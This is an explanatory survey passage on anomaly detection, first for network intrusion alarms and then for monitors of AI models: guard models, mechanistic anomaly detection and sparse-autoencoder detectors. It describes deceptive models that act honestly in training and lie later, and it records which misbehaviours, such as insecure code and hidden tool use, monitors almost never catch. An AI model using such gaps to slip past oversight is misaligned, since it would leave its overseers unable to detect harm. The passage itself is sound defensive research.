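Yang and colleagues note that the attack might have been hard to detect if the attacker had kept quiet after breaking in. Eleven attacks succeeded during the four years, and the network alarms could not have revealed four of them. In most of the eleven, the attacker got in through an existing user's account. The centre's researchers log in from all over the world, so an attacker with a valid password looks much like a researcher who is travelling. Alarms were also of little use when attackers stole only a few documents or sent only a few phishing e-mails. Account owners discovered two of the four missed attacks, and other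 people or tools found the rest. A detector that raises many false alarms can therefore still miss important attacks.

These alarms came from rules, not autoencoders, so they don't show how many false alarms a detector such as Kitsune would raise. They also came from one site, whose network is unusually open to outsiders, and Yang and colleagues don't expect the percentages to hold elsewhere. The mixture of causes probably does carry over, because an anomaly detector on the same network would encounter the same failed attacks and unusual but legitimate activity.

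### Unusual is not the same as malicious

A rule at least describes something its author considered suspicious, whereas an anomaly detector flags anything unusual. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson discussed this problem in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), which asks why security teams rarely used anomaly detectors despite years of academic research. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still treats their analysis as the reference on why machine learning is harder to apply to intrusion detection than to other problems.

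Sommer and Paxson's main claim is that finding attacks differs from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. Learning systems are good at recognising things that resemble their training examples. An online shop can recommend a book because many customers with similar purchases have bought it. An anomaly detector must instead flag anything that doesn't resemble its training examples. This would work if those examples covered every kind of normal behaviour, but real networks keep producing harmless behaviour that nobody has seen before.

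Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. If the shop recommends the wrong book, the customer ignores it. A spam filter can let doubtful messages through, because an occasional unwanted message does little harm. An intrusion detector can't safely favor one kind of error over the other, because false alarms use up analysts' time and a single missed attack may do serious damage.

Normal traffic also varies far more than people tend to expect. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of programs can all change greatly within hours or even seconds. Averages over longer periods are steadier but can hide a small attack, much as Ringberg and colleagues found when they grouped traffic too coarsely.

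Sommer and Paxson use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. If a detector correctly reports that a server's traffic no longer fits its usual profile, the operator still has to find out what changed and whether the site allows it. Even a perfect measure of how unusual the traffic is would not show whether it is allowed, because that depends on the site's policy. File sharing between users' computers, for example, may be acceptable at a university and forbidden at a bank, although the traffic looks the same.

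*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports several examples of this gap that security staff described. One team noticed a huge amount of a type of traffic it didn't normally see, and the networking staff who sat next to them didn't know where it came from. The source was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the team. Another analyst had learned to check customers' working hours, because a network with no traffic on a Friday might belong to a company in a country where Friday is a day off. In both cases the traffic really was unusual and the analysts needed information from outside it to explain it, so a more accurate model of past traffic would not necessarily have prevented the alarm.

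Sommer and Paxson argued from comparisons between tasks, not from an experiment, and they didn't conclude that machine learning was useless for security. They advised researchers to look for a specific kind of attack and to understand what their detector was responding to. A general search for anything unusual has no specific target and doesn't explain what the detector is responding to.

Security teams have adopted more machine learning since 2010, but false alarms are still an obstacle. Only two of the 20 practitioners whom Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed used machine-learning tools. One analyst expected such tools to raise many false alarms because people don't "do the same stuff every day". *BARS* (2026) says false alarms still limit the use of machine-learning detectors, even though the detectors' overall test scores have improved substantially.

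### Correct alarms that nobody needs

Researchers have disagreed about how much false alarms trouble security teams. In 2019, Kokulu and colleagues reported that the analysts they interviewed did not see false positives as a major problem. This surprised Alahmadi and colleagues, since 14 of the 20 people in their survey agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alarms from most intrusion detectors overwhelming. They interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security teams to find out why.

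One lead analyst estimated, rather than measured, that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This figure is the share of alarms that are false, which is different from the false-alarm rate. Axelsson's calculation shows that 99% of a detector's alarms can easily be false even when its false-alarm rate is only 0.1%.

Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from the interviews that most of these alarms were benign triggers. For example, one detector kept reporting computers with outdated versions of Java. The versions were vulnerable and the detector was working as intended, but many companies knew about them and kept them for business reasons. In this view, calling the alarms false positives wrongly suggests that the detector is broken. To avoid such alarms, it would need more information about the organisation, such as which machines are due for replacement or when a security scan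 is scheduled.

The counts from the supercomputing centre support this view, and show that precision depends heavily on which alarms count as correct. For the same set of alarms, precision is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. It is at least 76% if benign triggers are also included, on the grounds that the rules matched what they were supposed to match.

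The highest figure is too generous, however, because more than a third of the centre's benign triggers were notices that the monitoring tool had failed to record something, not detections of an attack. A match can also be correct only because the pattern is crude. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers sometimes try to insert it through a website's forms. Every time the company sold one of these tables, the detector reported an attack. The words matched the rule, but the analyst blamed the rule for ignoring their context.

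The distinction is even harder to apply to an anomaly detector, since its only pattern is "unusual". The new security tool and the quiet Friday both matched that pattern. By this standard, almost any harmless event that is truly rare would be a benign trigger, and only a badly fitted model would produce false alarms in the strict sense. The label helps developers decide what to fix, because an inaccurate model may need retraining, while a benign trigger calls for more context. It doesn't change how long an analyst spends on the alarm, unless the analyst can recognise a benign trigger at once.

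Recognising benign triggers often requires knowledge that nobody has written down. When Yang and colleagues looked for the most persistent attacker in their data, they found an address active on 573 days. It belonged to an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the centre's blocking system.

Analysts elsewhere also find the category of benign triggers hard to apply. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas, Kalajdjieski and colleagues, 2024) reports that analysts at Microsoft's customers graded 19% of security incidents (groups of related alarms) as true positives, 35% as false positives and 46% as "benign positives", Microsoft's nearest equivalent to benign triggers. When Microsoft trained a model to predict these grades, 81% of its errors in one region confused benign positives with one of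 the other two grades. Freitas and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition.

The 19% isn't comparable with the supercomputing centre's 0.01%. In Microsoft's data, analysts graded only some incidents, and the company limited how many incidents of the same type it included. Yang and colleagues counted individual alarms and treated an alarm as true only if the attack succeeded.

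### How analysts cope

Axelsson worried that low precision would teach security staff to ignore alarms, even when there were few enough to investigate them all. This problem, called alarm fatigue, predates computer networks. Axelsson cites a 1940s US Marine Corps manual that advises getting past electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones. *Cry Wolf* (2020) also cites research in which human operators performed worse when true events were rare and false alarms were common.

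The consequences can be serious. In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had spotted their malware, and security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the alarm. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Many security teams do the same because they don't trust their detectors enough to let them interrupt the business.

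Analysts therefore check alarms by hand. The analysts Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed started with the tools they trusted most, compared several sources and relied on their knowledge of the network. They had little respect for unexplained alarms, and one complained that commercial detectors often provided a single sentence of description, with no access to the logic behind it. A reconstruction error on its own explains even less, since it is just a number. Analysts who monitored networks for outside customers tended to report anything suspicious, partly because missing an attack could make them look incompetent or lead to fines.

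*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how well 12 full-time employees of one European security operations centre (SOC) judged alarms. The test used six real cases from the centre's records, including two true security problems. The participants had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm, and to explain why.

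The 12 participants judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly (83%). Only 22 answers combined a correct decision with a correct explanation, or 39% of all the explanations given. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan as harmless, and eight could say why, since the centre's database identified the scanner. Eleven correctly judged an alarm set off by harmless traffic from software developers, but only one gave the right reason. Some said the activity simply felt normal.

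Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who dismissed all six would have scored 67%, which makes the 83% less reassuring. At the supercomputing centre, where hardly any alarms came from successful attacks, dismissing every alarm would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every attack. How analysts handled the two true alarms matters more. Three of the 12 analysts dismissed a computer's attempt to contact an attacker's server, and one dismissed a malicious script. Two true alarms and one centre are too little evidence to estimate how often analysts miss attacks in general.

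Participants often complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was available in the logs or the database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to find and combine it quickly. They also concede that some participants may have understood a case but explained it badly. More experienced or confident participants did not reliably give better explanations.

Most participants in the exercise found the five minutes allowed per case too short, and a large volume of alarms would make the time pressure much worse. At the supercomputing centre, roughly 14,000 alarms a day remained after automatic blocking. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 140 people working eight-hour days, whereas the centre had nine people.

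Most teams can't solve this by hiring, so they also reduce the number of alarms. One common method is to add an exclusion, an exception that makes a rule ignore a known harmless case. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. One rule reported the deletion of important scheduled tasks, but upgrades of Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting it off. The maintainers changed the rule to ignore deletions by any machine account, which belongs to a computer rather than a person.

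Each exclusion may be sensible, but maintainers rarely check later whether it is still needed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 exclusions added and only 304 removed, and they estimate that 86.7% remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long when the rule was the only one in the collection that covered a particular attack technique. Of the exclusions that depend on a file's name or location, 64.1% would also apply to any program that an attacker without special privileges named to match, which would let the attacker avoid the alarm.

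## How do anomaly monitors for AI models work, and what do they catch?

Anomaly monitors for AI models measure how far a conversation, or the model's internal activity during it, differs from examples that developers consider safe. In tests they have caught harms that were missing from the labelled training data. They have also flagged large amounts of harmless text because it was unfamiliar, and missed harmful text that looked ordinary.

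### Harms that the labels don't cover

A common safeguard is a guard model, a language model that developers train on labelled conversations to sort new ones into safe and unsafe. It is hard to measure how well guard models detect new kinds of harm, because existing ones have trained on huge safety datasets and few known harms are new to them. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a restricted dataset, then testing them on seven kinds of misbehaviour they had excluded from it.

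A guard model with 9 billion parameters detected 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind when the threshold was set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raised an alarm. It detected an average of 31.3% for the seven new kinds. It still caught most replies in which the assistant tried to control the user, but fewer than half of the jailbreaks and none of the insecure code.

Feng and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help. They added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested the guard model on the remaining one, repeating this for each kind. To allow for similarities between the kinds, they compared the result with the combined alarms of guard models that had each trained on a single extra kind. The broader training clearly helped with scheming and with secret use of software tools, but it made little difference for most other kinds.

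Feng and colleagues propose running an anomaly detector alongside the guard model, so that a conversation can trigger an alarm if it looks either unsafe or unlike the training data.

### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious kind of monitor in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding information that a model has computed internally but does not include in its output.

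In Christiano's example, several cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. In all its training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake between two frames of video. If the system predicts this correctly, its predicted pictures look just like those of an undisturbed vault, so nobody can tell from the output that anything is wrong.

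However, the system reaches the two predictions in different ways. It normally predicts an unchanged picture because the diamond stays where it is, but in the robbery it predicts the same picture because the robber has copied the diamond's appearance. Mechanistic anomaly detection would find the normal explanation for an output in the model's internal workings, then check whether that explanation still holds for each new input.

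Christiano states the problem in terms of a number $f(x)$ that describes the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will look safe. Over the training data, this number varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to determine how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*)-\mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the same causes that made the number vary in training.

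This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may handle a very strange input normally, which is no reason for an alarm, or handle an ordinary input abnormally. Christiano hoped that the method would expose deceptive models, such as one that answers honestly during training because this helps it survive, and later lies when that serves its goals. Developers could then shut the model down and retrain it on the case that raised the alarm, although Christiano noted that even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous in some high-stakes situations.

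The proposal depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not yet have. Christiano also thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. The detectors researchers have since tested use a simpler hypothesis, that a model working in an unusual way will have statistically unusual activations. This is much easier to test, but it loses part of the proposal's appeal, because an unfamiliar input can produce unusual activations even when the model handles it normally.

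### Four anomaly scores

Liang and colleagues detect jailbreaks by using a model's activations to estimate how unsafe an input looks at each layer, then measuring an autoencoder's reconstruction error on those estimates. They tested the detector on three models that accept both images and text, using five kinds of jailbreak that were absent from training. Its average AUROC was about 0.9999 on each model.

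Liang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on only 320 safe inputs, but the classifiers that produced the estimates needed 100 pairs of labelled safe and unsafe questions. When they gave the autoencoder raw activations instead of the estimates, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model. A value below 0.5 means that attacks tended to have smaller errors than harmless inputs. Keeping the estimates but replacing the autoencoder with a simple limit for each layer gave an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.88. The autoencoder therefore improved detection a great deal, but only when it used estimates from classifiers trained on labelled examples.

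The near-perfect result also depended on which harmless inputs were tested. With a second set of harmless questions, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98. On one model, the average reconstruction error for the second set was 11 times that for the first.

**The residual of a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a bottleneck. Its middle layer can be wider than its input, because the training procedure penalises it for using many features at once. For an activation $a$, encoder $E$ and decoder $D$, the training loss is

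$$\lVert a-D(E(a))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert E(a)\rVert_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the active features' strengths, weighted by $\lambda$. A typical sparse autoencoder might turn 4,096 activation numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for any one input. The residual is the part of the activation the decoder fails to rebuild. If the network was trained only on safe text, a large residual suggests that the features of safe text are not enough to describe the new activation.

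**Mahalanobis distance.** This score needs no neural network of its own. The developer computes the mean $\mu$ of the activations on safe examples and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The distance of a new activation $x$ is

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The formula measures distance in units of normal variation, so a small step in a direction in which normal data vary little can count for more than a large step in a direction in which they vary a lot.

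In the toy network monitor from the opening section, normal traffic lay near the line on which a machine sends as much as it receives. Suppose the traffic centres on (10, 10), with a standard deviation of 2 along that line and 0.5 across it. The flood attack at (10, 2) has a distance of about 12. The hijacked relay at (30, 30), which the toy autoencoder rebuilt perfectly, has a distance of 14, so this score would catch it. But the harmless backup at (50, 10) still scores far higher than either attack, with a distance of 58.

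**Perplexity.** The closest counterpart of reconstruction error for text is how badly a language model predicts it. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, perplexity is usually defined as

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict safe conversations, so that a high perplexity would indicate a conversation unlike the safe ones. If the model gave every token in a conversation a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4.

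Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a few surprising tokens in a long text may barely change it. If 99 tokens each have a probability of one in four and one token has a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity only rises from 4 to about 4.2.

Feng and colleagues added perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to their guard model's score. They gave the anomaly scores as much weight as they could without reducing the detection of familiar harms. At a false-alarm rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations, the 9-billion-parameter monitor achieved these detection rates:

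| New kind of misbehaviour | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
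| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The gain of about eight percentage points comes mostly from harms that the guard model already caught fairly often. Detection improved most for jailbreaks, while the three kinds of harm at the bottom of the table were still almost never caught.

Adding anomaly scores can take less compute than using a larger guard model. In one family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both anomaly scores detected an average of 29.9% across the new harms, slightly more than the 28.5% detected by a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The benefit was less consistent in the other family. Its largest guard model improved only from 32.9% to 33.3% with both scores, though it reached 35.9% with Mahalanobis distance alone. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

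### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested mechanistic anomaly detection on language models with a known quirk. It trained them to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to follow a consistent but unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned what was normal from Alice's easy questions, then had to separate Alice's hard questions from Bob's.

In the group's early experiments in 2023, the detectors' average AUROC was 0.95, and it was close to 0.99 on tasks where the models had learned a strong quirk. But a detector could do well in this test just by responding to the name. So the researchers introduced 16 names that stood for Alice and 16 for Bob, and used different names for training the detector and testing it, which made detection harder on several tasks. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance was the best anomaly score for judging one question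 at a time, with an average AUROC of 0.87.

Scoring a batch of questions together raised the average to 0.94. The batch is an unlabeled mixture of Alice's and Bob's hard questions. The method rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted examples. If many of Bob's questions shift the activations the same way, the batch varies more in that direction, and questions far along it score higher.

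This works partly because Bob always follows the same rule. EleutherAI pointed out that the advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a different type. A batch method also has to wait for the batch, so it suits reviewing past conversations better than stopping a harmful action the first time it happens.

The researchers had kept another model, Llama 3.1 8B, in reserve to check their methods. EleutherAI reported that detection on this model was about as good as before for arithmetic but poor for every other task. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, give the average and best AUROC for each task across the detectors they tried:

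| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. The results on city populations and sentiment are more worrying, because Llama did learn the quirk on those tasks. Even the best detector barely beat chance on city populations.

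More sophisticated scores did not solve the problem. On Llama, two scores based on sparse autoencoder features had average AUROCs of 0.729 and 0.737, against 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. One of them counted the features that were active on a test question but had never been active on a trusted one. Across tasks and layers, its results correlated at 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance. The distance between the average activations for Alice and Bob mattered most. When these averages were close together, every score based on activations tended to fail.

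A change in normal data could also spoil the result. In a set of science questions, more than 99% of the easy examples had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". This imbalance was accidental, but it meant that even Alice's test questions differed from what the detector treated as normal. The best AUROC on this task was 0.642, on Mistral.

It is also unclear whether the successful detectors found unusual reasoning. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance worked slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.828) than on those where they disagreed (0.790). Christiano's proposal would call for this, since the model can reach the same answer in two ways. But one would expect the same result from a detector that responds to the kind of name in the question, regardless of how the model works out the answer.

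Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They considered the methods potentially useful in low-stakes settings but not yet good enough for high-stakes ones. Their tasks were simple and artificial, so the methods could perform better or worse in real use. EleutherAI put this work on hold, noting that a model could apparently develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

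### Chen and colleagues' test on six models

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive test of a reconstruction-error monitor on language-model activations. Anomaly detectors often perform badly on data with thousands of dimensions, because two points can differ in so many irrelevant ways. Chen and colleagues argue that activations are simpler than their number of dimensions suggests, because any one input uses few of a sparse autoencoder's features and similar inputs largely share the same ones.

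Their method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activation at the last token of its response, and convert it to 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder trained on safe examples.
2. Sort the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters of similar feature values.
3. Choose a small set of features to use for scoring, and ignore the rest.
4. Assign each new response to the nearest cluster, and score how badly it fits there.

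Chen and colleagues built two versions. The distance version takes the features most often active across all safe examples and adds up the differences on those features between the new response and the centre of its cluster. For each cluster, the reconstruction version learns a separate set of features and slightly adjusts the sparse autoencoder to fit. Its anomaly score is the difference between the activation and the adjusted autoencoder's reconstruction of it.

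They tested both on six models. The safe data consisted of about 206,000 responses per model, including answers to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions. The unsafe data covered three categories: requests for harmful content, toxic language, and adversarial attacks produced by eight methods. For comparison, they also trained a linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples. The detection rates below are averages over the three categories at a false-alarm rate of 5%:

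| Model | AUROC of reconstruction version | Detected by reconstruction version | Detected by Mahalanobis distance | Detected by supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.896 | 68.5% | 45.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.912 | 45.0% | 40.9% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.917 | 58.1% | 45.8% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.919 | 71.9% | 42.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.904 | 64.2% | 64.1% | 94.2% |
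| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.794 | 35.9% | 26.4% | 87.6% |

On the five larger models, the reconstruction version caught 45% to 72% of unsafe responses, and the probe caught 91% to 96%. Their AUROCs are closer, at about 0.90 to 0.92 for the reconstruction version and 0.97 to 0.99 for the probe. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many with far too many false alarms to be useful, so it can hide a large difference at the thresholds an operator might choose. The 5% threshold came from the test data, so these results don't show whether such a threshold would hold in use.

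The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of the harms in the test. It would lose that advantage against a new kind of harm. Chen and colleagues describe the gap as a tradeoff for not assuming that the harms are known in advance.

Simpler methods came close to the new method. Its average AUROC over the five larger models was 0.909 for the reconstruction version and 0.904 for the distance version. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several bell-shaped distributions to the raw activations without a sparse autoencoder, reached 0.903, and Mahalanobis distance reached 0.893. The new method's advantage over Mahalanobis distance was larger in detection rates, but the Gaussian mixture detected more than the reconstruction version on two of the five models.

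Their explanation for the results is also open to doubt. If similar inputs share a small set of features, choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster should work well. When Chen and colleagues tried this in the distance version, the average AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. The reconstruction version also uses separate features for each cluster, but it has to learn them.

### When harmless text looks stranger than harm

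The harmless responses in that comparison came from the same sources as the detector's training data. Chen and colleagues then added two harmless datasets that the detector had never seen. One contains descriptions of everyday situations with a choice of continuations, and the other contains ordinary requests to an AI assistant.

The distance version's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means that a randomly chosen harmless response looked more anomalous than a randomly chosen harmful one more often than not. The reconstruction version did worse, with AUROCs below 0.5 on all six models (0.31 to 0.48).

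The results for the distance version were as follows. The threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar safe responses, and "after" refers to a correction that uses some labels:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Unfamiliar harmless responses flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 15.5% | 1.5% |
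| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12.3% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92.0% | 0.2% |

Before the correction, the detector caught at most 30% of the unsafe responses at this threshold, and almost none on three of the models. These rates are lower than in the main test, probably in part because Chen and colleagues this time pooled all the unsafe responses instead of giving each category equal weight.

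Feng and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler experiment. They machine-translated safe conversations from their test data into Swahili, which changed the language but not the content. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share flagged to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%.

Sommer and Paxson described the same problem in network security, where a detector can correctly flag something as unusual without showing whether it matters. The problem also shows how far the tested detectors are from Christiano's proposal, since a model may answer a Swahili question for normal reasons even though its activations lie far from those of the English training data.

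### How many labels the repair needs

Chen and colleagues corrected their detector with labels for 1% of the unsafe responses and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, along with half of the familiar safe ones. They did not retrain it. Instead, they replaced the score $s$ of each response in cluster $c$ with

$$a_c\,s+b_c,$$

where the labels determine the two numbers $a_c$ and $b_c$ for each cluster. Clusters with few labels stay close to values fitted to all the labelled responses together.

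The correction has to differ between clusters, because applying the same positive multiplier and offset to every response would not change the order of the scores or the AUROC. Separate corrections can raise the scores in clusters where unsafe responses gather and lower them where unfamiliar harmless responses gather. The two groups did gather in different clusters, with half of the unsafe responses in two to nine clusters and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones in one to three others. A single threshold had suited the clusters badly from the start. On Llama 3, it was higher than every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe responses, but it flagged more than half of the safe responses in seven others.

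After the correction, which used 1% of the labels, both versions had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99, about the same as the supervised probe in this test. This is a large improvement, but the unsafe data contained about 314,000 responses per model, so 1% is roughly 3,100 labelled examples of harm. Even about ten examples of each kind raised the distance version's AUROC to between 0.73 and 0.89.

The labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test responses, so the experiment shows that a few labels can correct the detector's scores for known harms and known novelties. It doesn't show that the corrected detector would still catch harms missing from the labels, and catching those was the original reason for using anomaly detection. A new harm could become harder to detect if it fell into a cluster whose scores the correction had lowered.

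Feng and colleagues fixed their Swahili problem more easily, by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average detection rate for harms did not fall. But someone first has to notice that Swahili is causing the alarms and check that the conversations are harmless, and may have to do the same for the next unfamiliar language, subject or writing style.

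These methods reduce the need for labels but don't remove it. Liang and colleagues needed labelled harmful questions to build their features. Chen and colleagues' safe data included the safe parts of the harm datasets, such as correct refusals of attacks, which someone had to separate from the unsafe parts. EleutherAI's detectors needed a trusted set of questions that the model had answered normally. A developer doesn't need examples of each new harm, but still has to know which past behaviour was safe and which new behaviour is harmless. Chen and colleagues advise against using such a detector as a stand-alone replacement for supervised safety systems.

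### Why harmful text can look ordinary

Labels for harmless novelties can reduce false alarms. They do nothing for harmful text that looks normal in the first place. To rank texts by how likely they are to be harmful, a detector would ideally use the ratio

$$\frac{P(x\mid\text{harmful})}{P(x\mid\text{harmless})},$$

which compares how often a text such as $x$ occurs among harmful and harmless texts. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless text can estimate the bottom half of this ratio and has no information about the top half.

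Suppose one in 100,000 harmless conversations and one in 10 million harmful ones is a cooking question in Swahili. Suppose also that one in 1,000 harmless conversations and one in 20 harmful ones is a polite request to fix a certain kind of program. An anomaly detector ranks the cooking question as more suspicious because it is 100 times as rare among harmless conversations. But the ratio of frequency among harmful conversations to frequency among harmless ones is 0.01 for the cooking question and 50 for the programming request, so by this measure the programming request is 5,000 times as suspicious.

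More safe data would not fix this. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their distance version approaches an ideal version as the number of safe examples grows, but they point out that even the ideal version is not the best possible classifier of safe and unsafe text. How well it separates the two depends on what the unsafe text looks like, which can't be learned from safe data.

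Some of the misbehaviour in Feng and colleagues' test looks ordinary. In one conversation, a user asks for a pizza, and the assistant, which has no tool for ordering food, uses a mortgage calculator instead. Each part of the exchange is normal, and very few of its tokens have high perplexity. Extreme flattery is easier to detect because it fills the whole reply with unusual words. When a user boasts of murdering 13 people and the assistant praises this as an extraordinary achievement, many of the tokens have high perplexity.

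Different kinds of conversation can also produce similar activations. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of their largest guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Flattery and attempts to control the user fell near the same line, so adding Mahalanobis distance helped less with them. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representation can drop distinctions that were irrelevant in its training data, which would make a new kind of conversation resemble a familiar one.

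Insecure code and deception about tools lay further from the line. Adding Mahalanobis distance improved their detection rates by a large factor, but those rates had been close to zero. In all six guard models that Feng and colleagues trained, the detection rate for insecure code stayed at or below 4% even with anomaly scores added.

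## Does a threshold chosen on test data hold in use?

A threshold chosen on test data often doesn't hold in use. One that gives a false alarm rate of 5% on the data used to set it can give a rate above 25% on prompts from real users.

A threshold chosen on test data can perform poorly in use for several reasons. The calibration set, the harmless examples from which the developer chooses the threshold, may be too small. Harmful and harmless scores may overlap so much that no threshold separates them well. The harmless traffic in use may also differ from the calibration set. Gao (2026) tests for these problems separately in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* because they need different remedies. More examples of the same kind help only when the calibration set is too small.

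### Thresholds fitted to the test data

Like Mirsky and colleagues with Kitsune, Chen and colleagues took their thresholds from the test data, which an operator can't do. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, found a similar practice in intrusion detectors that work on system logs. These detectors turn the logs into a graph whose nodes are programs, files and network connections, then look for nodes that behave unusually. Four of the nine published implementations that Moon and colleagues inspected used the labels of the test attacks to choose a setting.

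The paper on MAGIC, one of the four, describes a threshold based on the false-alarm rate for harmless data, but the released code picks the threshold that catches a fixed share of the test attacks. ThreaTrace's code keeps retraining the detector until it finds more than 80% of the test attacks with a precision above 70%. Orthrus and Velox save several versions of the model during training and report the one that does best on the test.

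To measure how much this helps, Moon and colleagues took 160 trained models of Orthrus and Velox and compared the version that scored best on the test data with the last version saved. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of attack campaigns found. Without the test labels, the average score fell by between 0.16 and 0.33. For Orthrus on one computer's logs, it fell from 0.57 to 0.27. The ranking of the two detectors on each computer did not change, so a reader could have trusted it even though the scores were too high.

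Changing only the threshold can greatly change the number of false alarms. Moon and colleagues ran another detector, Kairos, with a cutoff of 100, a constant from a shared research toolkit. It flagged all four periods that contained attacks and one harmless period. When they lowered the cutoff to about 5, the highest score from attack-free data, it flagged the same four periods and 38 harmless ones.

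### How many harmless examples are enough?

Gao uses a standard statistical bound to work out how many harmless examples an operator needs to set a threshold.

Suppose the operator will accept a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ and puts the threshold at the highest of $m$ harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate can exceed $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ examples came from the highest-scoring share $\alpha$ of harmless traffic. If the examples are independent, the probability of this is $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep it at or below a small number $\delta$, the operator needs

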